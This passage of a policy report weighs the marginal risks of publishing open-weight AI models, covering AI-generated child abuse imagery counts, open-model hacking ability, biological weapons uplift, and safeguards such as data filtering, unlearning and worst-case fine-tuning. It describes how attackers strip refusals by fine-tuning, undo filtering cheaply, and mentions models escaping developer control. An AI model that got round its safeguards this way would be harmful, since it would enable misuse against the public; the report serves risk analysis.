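Here p1 is the chance of a particular harm if the developer publishes the model, p0 is the chance if it does not, and H is the size of the harm.

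Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that criminals will use AI to shut down a certain group of hospitals, and that publishing Wren would raise this to 3%. An attack would cost $50 million. The marginal risk of publishing Wren is then (0.03 − 0.02) × $50 million, or $500,000 a year. Blaming Wren for the whole 3% would give $1.5 million, three times the correct figure. It would also be wrong to say that publishing Wren adds no risk because hackers existed long before it.

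Marginal risk depends heavily on what else is available. If another company has already published a model almost as good as Wren, p0 might be 2.9%, and the marginal risk of publishing Wren would fall to $50,000. Marginal risk can also be negative. If the hospitals' own staff used Wren to find and fix security holes, p1 might be only 1.5%, and publication would save $250,000 a year.

Some harms happen thousands of times a year, so the chance of at least one case is 100% whatever Wren's maker does. For these harms, the expected number of cases with and without publication can replace the two probabilities.

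p0 is hard to estimate because nobody can observe what would have happened if the developer had made the other choice. Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that comparisons of marginal risk can mislead unless people agree on what to compare the model with. A developer that wants to publish can pick the comparison that makes the added risk look smallest.

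Comparing each new model only with the one before it can hide a gradual increase in risk. Suppose ten companies publish models one after another, and each model raises the chance of the hospital attack by half a percentage point. Each company can truthfully report a marginal risk of $250,000 a year. Together they have raised the chance from 2% to 7%, which adds $2.5 million a year in expected costs. Marginal risk is the right measure for a decision about one model, but governments also need to track the total.

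### Sexual abuse imagery

The Internet Watch Foundation is a British organisation that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to have it removed. Its *Harm without limits* (2026) describes open-source systems as offenders' "tool of choice" for making such material with AI. Offenders can run these systems at home, where no company filters their requests. They also fine-tune the models on abuse images and trade the results. In December 2025, analysts found 202 such models on one dark-web forum, including some made to produce likenesses of known victims, child actors or young athletes.

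One of those victims is a woman the IWF calls Olivia. Someone she trusted abused her between the ages of three and eight, and pictures of the abuse spread widely online. She is now in her twenties. Analysts have found free files, trained on those pictures, that let strangers generate new images of her as a child.

The IWF's counts of AI-generated child sexual abuse material have risen, but unevenly. Its analysts confirmed 8,029 realistic images and videos in 2025. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives a total of 15,036 for 2024 and 2025 together, which implies about 7,000 for 2024, almost all of them still images. In 2025, still images fell to about 4,500, while videos rose from 13 to 3,443. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports 6,310 images for the first half of 2026, 40% more than in all of 2025, although 2025 was a low year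 for still images.

AI-generated material is still a small part of what the IWF handles. The IWF confirmed 491 reports of realistic AI imagery in 2025. The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026) puts the IWF's total confirmed reports at 312,030, so the AI share was about 0.16%. The true number of AI images is certainly higher than the IWF's count, because analysts cannot see what offenders keep on their computers or send through encrypted networks. The count also depends on where analysts look and what the public reports, so a rise in the count does not necessarily mean an equal rise in the crime.

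Offenders could try to use closed services instead of published models, but many don't want to. Some forums ban members who make abuse imagery with online tools, such as xAI's Grok Imagine, because the company running the tool might keep records that identify the user. For these offenders a closed model is a poor substitute, so p0 is well below p1.

The sudden rise in videos also suggests that publication adds to misuse. Several developers released open video models in 2025, and the IWF's analysts saw offenders start using them immediately. The IWF suggests that these releases may have contributed to the rise, but it does not record which model produced which video. Offenders may also have made some of the videos in place of still images, which would not add to the total amount of abuse material.

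Closed services can also cause harm on a large scale. Around the start of 2026, people used Grok to digitally undress women and children in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 23,000 sexualised images that appeared to show children in 11 days. Many of these might not meet the legal definition that the IWF applies, so its count is not comparable with this estimate. xAI restricted the feature after a public outcry, but nobody can restrict an image model that offenders have already downloaded.

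Some harm is hard to assign to either kind of model. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* gives figures from Report Remove, a service that helps British children get sexual images of themselves taken offline. In the first half of 2026, children made 420 reports about images they believed to be fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. The figures include images edited without AI and do not separate images made with open models from those made with commercial "nudify" apps.

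The evidence that offenders misuse published models is strong, because investigators have found the models, the images and the offenders' own discussions of them. The evidence on how much publication adds to the misuse is moderate. Offenders prefer offline tools, which suggests that publication adds a lot, but nobody has measured the difference.

How much risk the next release adds depends on the kind of model. Another image generator no better than those offenders already have would add little, while the first open model that could make long, convincing videos of a real person would add much more. Publishing a text model such as Wren would have little effect on imagery, however capable the model was. Image generators usually take far less computing power to train than the largest language models, so a law that applies only above a computing threshold like California's would miss most of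 the models responsible for this harm.

### Cyberattacks with published models

There are fewer documented cases of cyberattacks with open models. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team described LAMEHUG, a malicious program that used an open-weight Qwen model to write commands for collecting documents from infected computers. The team linked it to APT28, a Russian military hacking group. Publication probably added little to the attack, because a competent programmer could have written the commands, and the program reached Qwen through an online service that could have blocked it.

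Criminals also seem willing to use whichever model works. In 2025, the security company Cato Networks examined two chatbots sold to criminals under the name WormGPT. One ran on Mistral's open-weight model Mixtral, and the other on Grok.

Tests of what models can do are more informative than these few cases. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compares open and closed models on short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and on complete attacks against simulated company networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported the results in July 2026. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it matched a closed model almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimated that open models trailed by four to seven months, down from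 six to ten months for most of 2025.

Later estimates are similar. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI, on which GLM-5.3 was the strongest open model. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) tested both models on three new simulated networks in December and concluded that the gap had "broadly held".

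| Estimate | Open model | Closed models it matched | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| Barry, combined index | GLM-5.3 | The best at the time | 6–7 months |
| AISI, December 2026, simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | About 5 months, from June to the release of the weights |

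Kimi K3.1 Pro's result is surprising because Moonshot says it removed data about hacking from the model's training. Either the removal had little effect, or the model would have been even stronger without it.

A gap of a few months between open and closed models can mean a large difference in ability. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of security tasks leading models could reliably complete, measured by how long a human expert would need, was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, closed models can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as open ones can.

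The gap was wider for some of the hardest work. In July, UK AISI and CAISI tested whether models could turn 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. The best closed models produced the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine, for 20 of the flaws on average. Kimi K3 produced it for none. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found that open models, though catching up quickly, were less reliable in long operations, where a model has to recover from setbacks.

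Attackers can partly make up for a model's unreliability by trying again. Kimi K3 completed AISI's older simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company in one of ten attempts, whereas two closed models succeeded in six and seven. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and does not affect the others, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts are also affordable. AISI estimated that one long attempt cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with $85 for Claude Opus 4.5, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. On a real network, however, a failed attempt might set off an alarm, which the simulation did not penalize.

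### What happens if the gap holds?

On December 1, 2026, AISI published results for Zero Energy, a simulated company network much harder to attack than its earlier ones, with stronger security and no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR had tested in June, never broke in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

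OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. If open models remain four to seven months behind, anyone will be able to download a model with similar hacking ability between March and June 2027. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale in October, so this could happen somewhat sooner.

The testers switched off both models' safeguards against hacking. This makes the test an unrealistic guide to what most criminals could achieve with a closed model, but it would be more realistic for an open model with the same ability, because criminals could remove the safeguards. The test was also easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network and a mistake in the setup gave the models extra access at the start.

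The forecast could also be wrong because the gap is only a pattern in past releases. In July, AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat closed models' large advances that spring. By December, Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched a closed model released after those advances, which makes the forecast more credible. But neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed AISI's hardest network. Moonshot or Zhipu might also keep its next model closed, as Alibaba did with Qwen4-Max.

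An attacker could get more out of a weaker model by giving it better tools. Booz Allen argues that tests of models alone understate the risk, which comes from the whole system, including the software that directs the model. AISI likewise thinks it slightly underestimated open models in July because it did not adapt its methods to get the most out of them.

There is strong evidence that published models can attack weakly defended networks, because AISI and its American counterpart have measured it repeatedly, but only weak evidence that publication has already caused much additional damage. The forecast for 2027 is less reliable than the first claim and more reliable than the second, and it is reliable enough to justify preparation. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has told organisations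 to reassess their resilience now.

### Do the same tools help defenders?

Supporters of publication reply that a model that can find security holes is also useful to the people who fix them. A hospital could use Wren to search its own systems for flaws before criminals find them, and it may not have access to a comparable closed model. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* reports that only a few hundred approved organisations can use the American models that are best at hacking, and points out that whoever draws up such a list can't know who will be attacked next. It argues that most governments and companies may have to build their defences on open models for now. Hugging Face had already used an open model to investigate its break-in.

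This is a good reason not to count every gain in hacking ability as harm. But attackers and defenders do not benefit equally from the same model. Suppose Wren can find 20 flaws in the hospital's systems, and the staff fix 18 of them in the first month. A criminal using Wren needs only one of the other two. Once the staff have fixed all 20, the hospital is safer than it was before Wren came out. Publication could therefore increase attacks at first and reduce them later, and the organisations slowest to fix their flaws would suffer most before then.

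Zhang adds that defenders cannot yet fully trust AI tools in the important systems that attackers are most likely to target. A hospital cannot let an AI tool change its network if the tool might turn off the wrong machine, but criminals can tolerate a tool that fails nine times in ten. Zhang also cites an early poll of experts suggesting that attackers may gain more, at least in the short term.

AISI treats the gap between open and closed models as time for defenders to use the best closed models to fix flaws before criminals get an equally capable open one. Defenders without access to those closed models benefit less from the delay. Giving more hospitals and small governments access, after verifying their identities, would provide part of the benefit of publication without giving criminals the same ability. It would not help defenders in countries that American companies refuse to serve.

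The defenders' argument is much weaker for the other two harms. Removing abuse images does not require the model that made them, and scientists cannot develop and distribute a vaccine as quickly as a programmer can fix a server.

### Biological weapons

No publicly documented biological attack has involved help from a published AI model. Even a small increase in the chance of one could matter, because the harm might be enormous. If publishing a model added one in 100,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 10 million people, the marginal risk would be 100 expected deaths a year. No experiment could detect such a small change in probability, so researchers study whether models make particular steps of an attack easier.

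AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models outperform experts with PhDs on written tests of troubleshooting laboratory work in biology and chemistry. It also cites outside estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to eight months in general ability. AISI's estimates for hacking don't necessarily apply to biology, because a model may be strong in one and weak in the other.

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI made an unusually direct attempt to measure how much risk publication would add. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how researchers fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology, as a hostile user might, and compared it with other models. The fine-tuned version did worse overall than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its threshold for high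 risk. Compared with existing open models, it might slightly increase what people could do in biology. OpenAI published gpt-oss partly because of these results.

Zhang's account of the same tests is less reassuring. On questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, gpt-oss scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model. DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2, which were already public, performed about as well. The best models scored within five points of the estimate for human experts.

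The two accounts are compatible. If several open models already have an ability, one more adds little, which is what marginal risk is supposed to show. The comparison with o3 is less reassuring, because OpenAI could filter requests to o3 and ban users, so a published model with the same ability would carry a greater risk of misuse. OpenAI was also judging its own product, though outsiders can repeat some of the work on the published weights.

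Knowing the right answer is also different from being able to do the laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups of about equal size. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, while the other had only the internet. Both groups attempted tasks in a real laboratory, chosen to resemble steps in producing a virus. Of the people with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

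The trial is the best direct evidence on novices, and it counts against the claim that test scores translate easily into laboratory skill. But only four people in one group and five in the other succeeded, so the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. When the researchers combined the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (meaning AI made success less likely) to 2.62.

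The trial also tested models that are now well over a year old. If open models trail by four to eight months, people could download something comparable by early 2026. The result is mildly reassuring about open models from around that time, but not about models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. It doesn't show how much a model would help a trained biologist, who has the laboratory skills that novices lack and may need advice only on a few difficult steps.

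Developers of closed models have become less confident that they can rule out their models giving serious help with weapons of mass destruction. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not exclude the possibility that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Zhang recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help state programmes with moderate resources to develop weapons of mass destruction. The company added that ruling out the next level of danger might soon be difficult or impossible with current methods. These companies were reporting uncertainty and had not found that the models were dangerous. Such uncertainty matters more for open models, because a developer that has underestimated the danger of a closed model can still tighten its filters.

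The evidence on whether AI models help people make biological weapons is weak either way. Tests show that models have relevant knowledge, and the one large trial found no clear benefit to novices, but neither measures how much a current open model would help someone determined to cause harm. A larger trial could estimate this better if it used a recent open model with its refusals removed, as such a person would, and included people with some laboratory training.

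## Can a model be made safe to publish?

Wren's developer loses control of the model when it publishes the weights, so any lasting protection has to be built into them. Before release, the developer can keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, train the model to resist tampering, and test what a determined misuser could do with it. Keeping dangerous knowledge out has been the most effective of these so far, but it works much better against some dangers than others, and anyone with the right data can undo it cheaply.

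### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Most safety training comes after a model has learned from its training text. It teaches the model to refuse questions about weapons, for example, but the model still has the knowledge, and fine-tuning can make it answer them. Data filtering removes dangerous texts before training starts, so the model never learns from them.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on language models with 6.9 billion parameters, which they trained from scratch. They used an AI model to draw up a list of suspicious terms from 24,453 biology documents, then searched the training text for those terms. The search flagged just over 8% of the training documents. A second program, trained on examples that experts had labelled, could review these and keep the harmless ones, but in the strictest version the researchers skipped this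 step and removed every flagged document. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

The researchers measured the models' knowledge of material related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. They had to correct the standard test first, because always choosing the longest of the four answers gave a score of 46%. On a version that did not show the options together, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered model in unrelated subjects.

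The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of biology text, in about 10,000 small adjustments, or steps. The filtered models resisted substantially throughout, whereas safeguards added after training had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles didn't weaken the filtering's effect. This would matter to a hospital that wants to adapt Wren to its own work without removing any safeguards.

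Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases about medicine from the training data, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A travel article with two sentences about treating malaria would lose only those sentences. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the filtered model matched an unfiltered one trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. Filtering slightly reduced the model's knowledge of biology, which is close to medicine, but didn't reduce its knowledge of more distant subjects.

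Rathi and Radford gave the same refusal training to an unfiltered model and to one whose training data had been filtered word by word. The filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often. Some researchers had feared the opposite, that a model with little knowledge of a subject would fail to recognise the questions it should refuse.

A weak filter may achieve very little. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss, it reused existing filters for hazardous material and cut several biology datasets by about half. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model that OpenAI had trained without cutting the biology data in this way. A law that merely required developers to "filter" their data could therefore provide almost no protection.

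### What it costs to put the knowledge back

Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning need not take much time or money. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one of the attacks in *Deep Ignorance* would take about ten hours on a single advanced chip and cost about $50. If cost rose in proportion to model size, the same amount of training on a model 100 times larger would cost about $5,000.

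Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Biologists use such models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein, and developers usually publish the weights. The researchers trained models of five sizes, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering made the models worse at viral proteins and hardly affected their performance on other proteins. It also had more effect on larger models, as Rathi and Radford had found with text.

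Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance. The most expensive case, in a model with 3 billion parameters, cost between $47 and $79. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is moderately effective but not durable against someone with the relevant data and a modest budget.

O'Brien and colleagues accept that computing is cheap but argue that data may be the real obstacle. The research datasets and tests used in their attack cost more than $200,000 to make, and data that is actually dangerous would probably be harder to assemble. This is a serious barrier for an amateur, but a much lower one for a state laboratory with its own experts, or where the missing data is already in public databases, as many viral sequences are.

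Only one skilled group needs to get past a filter. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the Chinese developer Zhipu helped write as Z.AI, points out that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the altered version. Ordinary users then only have to download it. A filter that can be undone with $80 of computing is therefore not enough, because it has to stop the most capable person who is willing to share the result.

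A user can also give the model the knowledge it lacks. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the filtered models a passage containing each answer. The models did well because they could still read and reason. The researchers reply that someone who can find the right passage could read it without the model's help. That is a fair reply for a single fact, but it is weaker for a long project in which the model does the searching. Casper and colleagues note that human experts are better than novices at finding answers in their own field, but they knew of no direct test of whether the same is true of large models. It is therefore unclear how much the missing knowledge would limit a model with a search engine.

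### Which dangers filtering can reduce

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training text works for precise knowledge that a model can learn only from a small share of that text. Much of the specialist biology that worries governments fits this description, but not every danger does.

| Danger | Where the model's ability comes from | Probable effect of filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Specialist facts in a small share of texts | Useful, until someone with the right data restores the knowledge |
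| Cyberattacks | Largely general skill in programming and solving problems | Small, unless the developer accepts a worse programmer |
| Sexual abuse imagery | General skill in making images, plus images offenders already have | Small once offenders fine-tune the model |
| Abusive text and compliance with harmful requests | Habits of language that need no special knowledge | Small, and sometimes harmful |

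Cyberattacks are the hardest case for a developer who wants to sell a useful model. To repair a faulty program, Wren has to find the fault and understand what it lets someone do, and an attacker needs the same skill. The developer could delete hacking manuals from the training data, but Wren would still learn most of that skill from ordinary code and bug reports. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can limit harmful abilities so closely tied to useful ones.

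OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss support this doubt. The model failed at hacking tasks mostly because it managed its time badly, used its tools clumsily or stopped too early. Few of the failures were specific to security. A developer that corrects those weaknesses to improve a model's programming will probably make the model better at hacking too. Zhipu titled its August 2026 announcement of GLM-5.3 "Frontier Coding with Emergent Cyber Capabilities", which suggests that hacking skill came along with programming skill. Kimi K3.1 Pro also matched a leading closed model on simulated attacks, even though Moonshot had removed hacking data.

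The argument that data is scarce fails for sexual abuse imagery. Developers should keep abuse images out of their training data, but offenders hold large collections and already fine-tune models on them, so they can supply whatever the developer left out.

Filtering abusive language out of training data has given mixed results. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained with it. A model doesn't need rare facts to insult someone, and it may be better at avoiding insults if it can recognise them.

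### Training a model to resist tampering

Retraining a large model from scratch is very expensive, so a developer may want to protect one that has already learned dangerous material. One approach is unlearning, in which further training scrambles the model's internal activity on a chosen subject and leaves the rest alone. In tamper-resistant training, the developer also simulates the fine-tuning an attacker might do, adjusts the model so that this fine-tuning achieves less, and repeats the process many times.

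These methods have mostly disappointed. Their inventors often report that a model withstood hostile fine-tuning on thousands or even tens of thousands of examples. According to Casper and colleagues, when other researchers attacked the same kinds of defence, the best lasted only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated leading unlearning methods. The defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. The gap between the inventors' results and those of other researchers is a good reason not to accept a developer's own claim that its model resists tampering.

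This is probably because unlearning hides knowledge without erasing it. Rathi and Radford found that a model that had gone through unlearning needed only one-thirteenth as much new text to recover its medical knowledge as a model whose training data had been filtered word by word.

The two approaches can still complement each other. O'Brien and colleagues added a related method called circuit breaking to their filtered models, and it stopped the models from using passages that contained the answers. The combination gave the best protection overall. Every defence they tested failed when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the missing information.

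They also trained the filtered models on false biology documents, hoping that false information would be harder to overcome than ignorance. This brought no clear benefit and often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that even inaccurate texts made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

Newer work tries to build resistance into the original training. *DETER* (2026) explores whether a developer can make a model harder to fine-tune on a dangerous subject by using the dangerous material in training instead of filtering it out. Other researchers train a model so that knowledge of a dangerous subject collects in one part of the network, which the developer can cut out before release. Wren's maker could then publish the reduced version and give approved laboratories the complete one. However, Tse and colleagues report that researchers have shown the technique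 to work only at small scale.

### Testing what a misuser could make of the model

Because safeguards may not last, a developer also needs to know what its model could do without them. An ordinary safety test can't show this, because if Wren refuses every dangerous question, the developer learns only that the safeguards are still in place. In a worst-case test, the developer removes the safeguards from a private copy, as an attacker might, and makes that copy as dangerous as it can.

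OpenAI tested how an attacker might retrain gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of more than a million dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which reduced refusals to nearly zero and left its other abilities intact. They then trained one copy in biology, with access to a web browser, and another in hacking.

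The biology copy did worse overall than o3, which had fallen short of OpenAI's "High" threshold. A model reaches that threshold in biology if it can give a novice meaningful help to create a known biological threat. On tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, the copy scored about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points higher than a version of DeepSeek R1 that could browse the web.

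Zhang reports that o3 scored 1.2 percentage points higher than the fine-tuned copy of gpt-oss on a test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that laboratory workers rarely write down. OpenAI's own documents disagree about which model scored higher. The text of the research paper puts the fine-tuned copy one point above o3, while OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) ranks o3 first. The researchers tested a nearly finished version of gpt-oss, and the model card reports results for the released one, which may explain part of the difference.

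The paper warns that the margin of error on some tests is several points, so a gap of about one point can't show which model is better. It does show that OpenAI was about to publish a model with roughly the same score on this test as one it kept on its own servers. The test was multiple choice, and all the models did better on it than most of the experts with PhDs. But on open questions about what had gone wrong in a laboratory procedure, every model scored below the median expert's 42%.

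The hacking results were more reassuring at the time. Extra training barely improved gpt-oss, and neither it nor o3 could complete any of five simulated network attacks unaided. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each puzzle to solve 75% of a professional-level security set. An attacker could make that many attempts only where failures go unnoticed, such as on a private copy of a program.

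OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its methods. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as urgent. The company's internal safety group concluded that even the fine-tuned copies fell short of the "High" threshold.

That conclusion depended on the model's limited ability, since its refusals had almost completely disappeared. The same procedure might lead to a very different conclusion for a stronger model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can now download, performs far better on simulated attacks than gpt-oss did. Wallace and colleagues wrote that even small open models might eventually reach the "High" threshold, and that continuing to release models safely would probably require new methods.

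A worst-case test can also underestimate how dangerous a model could become. OpenAI's specialist datasets were fairly small, its software for directing the model was simple, and it didn't try restoring the texts it had filtered out. People will keep finding better ways to use a published model for years after the test. Zhang quotes the AI researcher David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

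The estimate of marginal risk also shifted while OpenAI was still testing gpt-oss. Alibaba and Moonshot released open models that were about as good at biology, so gpt-oss looked like less of an advance than it would have a few weeks earlier. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend considering a model's absolute risk as well.

Even so, this kind of test is the most useful of the three measures for deciding whether to release a model, because it can reveal that the model is too dangerous to publish. Developers that rely on filtering or tamper resistance also need it to find out whether those measures worked. But a university or small company could hardly afford to imitate an attacker with a million-dollar budget, so a law requiring such tests for every model would stop many harmless releases.

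### Which problems remain unsolved

Casper and colleagues list 16 technical problems that stand in the way of managing the risks of open-weight models.

| Stage | Unsolved problems |
|---|---|
| Choosing the training data | How well filtering works for different harms; how to filter huge collections in many languages and media; how dangerous abilities arise from harmless-looking data |
| Training | How to make unlearning withstand tampering; how to change a model's beliefs without side effects; how to stop a model from using harmful information it looks up |
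| Testing | How to build reliable tests of tampering; which modifications to include in a worst-case test; how to identify the attacks and defences that matter; how to test thousands of models |
| Releasing in stages | How to protect the withheld part of a divided model; how to make divided models fast and cheap enough; whether special hardware or encryption could control use |
| Tracking after release | How to make identifying marks survive changes to a model; how to trace models' ancestry on a large scale; how to prove affordably how a developer trained a model |

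Staged release includes arrangements short of full publication. For example, Wren's maker could let people download most of the model and keep the rest on its own servers, so that nobody could run Wren without the company. Attackers can easily reconstruct the missing part of a small model, and nobody knows how much harder this would be with a large one. Encryption could let users run a model without being able to read its weights, but it is practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, a tiny fraction of Kimi K3's size.

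A simpler kind of staged release needs no new technology. In August 2026, Zhipu let selected security partners examine GLM-5.3 first, then widened access through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety tests. The delay gave the partners time to find problems while the company could still correct them, but it gave the company no control over the model once the weights were out.

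Progress on tracking would help investigators more than it would prevent misuse. An identifying mark in Wren's weights might show that a criminal's model was derived from Wren, but fine-tuning or compressing a model can remove current marks. Proof of training could eventually let a developer show that it had left certain data out without revealing the rest of its data, but producing such a proof for a large model would currently take far too much computing power.

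Few developers report using even the methods that exist. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families released between January and October 2025. The documentation for six mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, sometimes in a single sentence. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing what tampering could do, and no developer mentioned training a model to resist it. Some may have done more than they reported. But companies have little commercial reason to pay for this work, because customers don't choose a model for how well it resists criminal misuse, and they may switch to a competitor if a safeguard damages the model's other abilities.

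## What would a duty to publish look like?

Few people have proposed a law that would make AI companies publish their models, and the proposals differ on how much a company would have to release. *An open letter to Dario* (Gold, 2026) asked for the weights of every model a company offers to the public. *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) would let companies keep their large models private if they published small ones made from them. A law could also require publication only once a model is old, or only from companies that trained on other people's work. Some free-software advocates would rather use copyright licences, which need no new law.

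| Proposal | Who must publish | What | When | If the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold's rule | Any company that offers a model to the public | The weights | The day the model comes out | No exception, but the company can decline to offer the model |
| Analog models | Developers of frontier models | A model 0.5–5% as large | One to three months later | A security check, with no stated consequence for failing it |
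| Delayed release | Whoever the law names | The full weights | After a fixed time or at retirement | The law would need an exception |
| Price of training data | Companies that train on public or unlicensed work | The weights, sometimes with the data and code | On release, or after a court case | Mostly not addressed |
| Copyleft | Developers who train on work under such a licence | The model, sometimes with the data | When they distribute the model | Left to other laws |

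### Publishing every model on sale

Gold, an engineer who builds computer systems for AI, addressed his letter to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. On September 12, 2026, Amodei had promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic and asked governments to require the same of its competitors. Gold replied the same day that such rules would protect Anthropic. He argued that officials would need the leading companies' help to write the rules, because nobody else understands the technical details well enough. Officials would then add another rule after every incident, and only large companies could afford the lawyers to keep up.

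Gold's much simpler alternative would require a company that offers a model to the public to publish the weights on the same day. The rule has no size threshold, so it would apply to a start-up as well as OpenAI. It exempts models that a company uses only internally or for research, though governments could still get access to those. Gold doesn't mention training data, code or licence terms. This is one writer's proposal, published on his own website.

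The tenants' charity would gain a lot from Gold's rule, which would give it the model that letting agents actually use, not just the models companies choose to release. The charity could test Wren without the filters, and other people could repeat the tests after Wren's maker had moved on to a new version. Tan and colleagues warn that only a small elite has the money, computers and engineers to use raw weights, but the charity could rent Wren from any company that hosted it. The charity still couldn't search the training data for the source of a prejudice, or see the instructions that a letting agent had added.

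Gold is too confident in saying there is "nothing in it to game or dodge". Wren's maker could sell access to a few hundred companies under contract and argue it had not offered Wren to the public. It could also build Wren into a letting website and say it was offering only the website. Legislators could cover any model whose answers reach customers, but that would make the rule longer, and companies would lobby over its wording, which Gold wants to avoid.

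The exemption for internal models leaves a bigger gap. Wren's maker could keep a much stronger model for its own staff, train Wren on that model's answers, and publish only Wren.

Most AI companies make money by selling access to their models, so they currently have a good reason to sell their best ones. But a strong model is also valuable to a company that keeps it to itself. By METR's calculation, one of Anthropic's own indicators showed AI nearly doubling the speed of the company's research. If a law made selling models less profitable, more companies would probably keep their best ones for their own research.

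Gold could reply that a model used only inside the company can't treat tenants unfairly. That is true, but such a model can still escape its developer's control. If internal models were exempt, outsiders would know least about the models most likely to escape.

### Would Gold's rule slow AI down?

Gold wants the rule to slow the development of frontier models. He doesn't explain how it would do this or mention investment, but the rule would most likely work by reducing what companies can earn from training a model.

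Wren's maker needed to sell 100 trillion tokens at $4 per million to recover the $300 million it spent on training. If other hosts charged $1.50 from the first day, the company would have to match that price. Even if it kept every customer, it would earn only 50 cents per million tokens above the $1 running cost, or $50 million, and lose $250 million. An investor who expected this would put no more than $50 million into training, unless the company had another way to profit.

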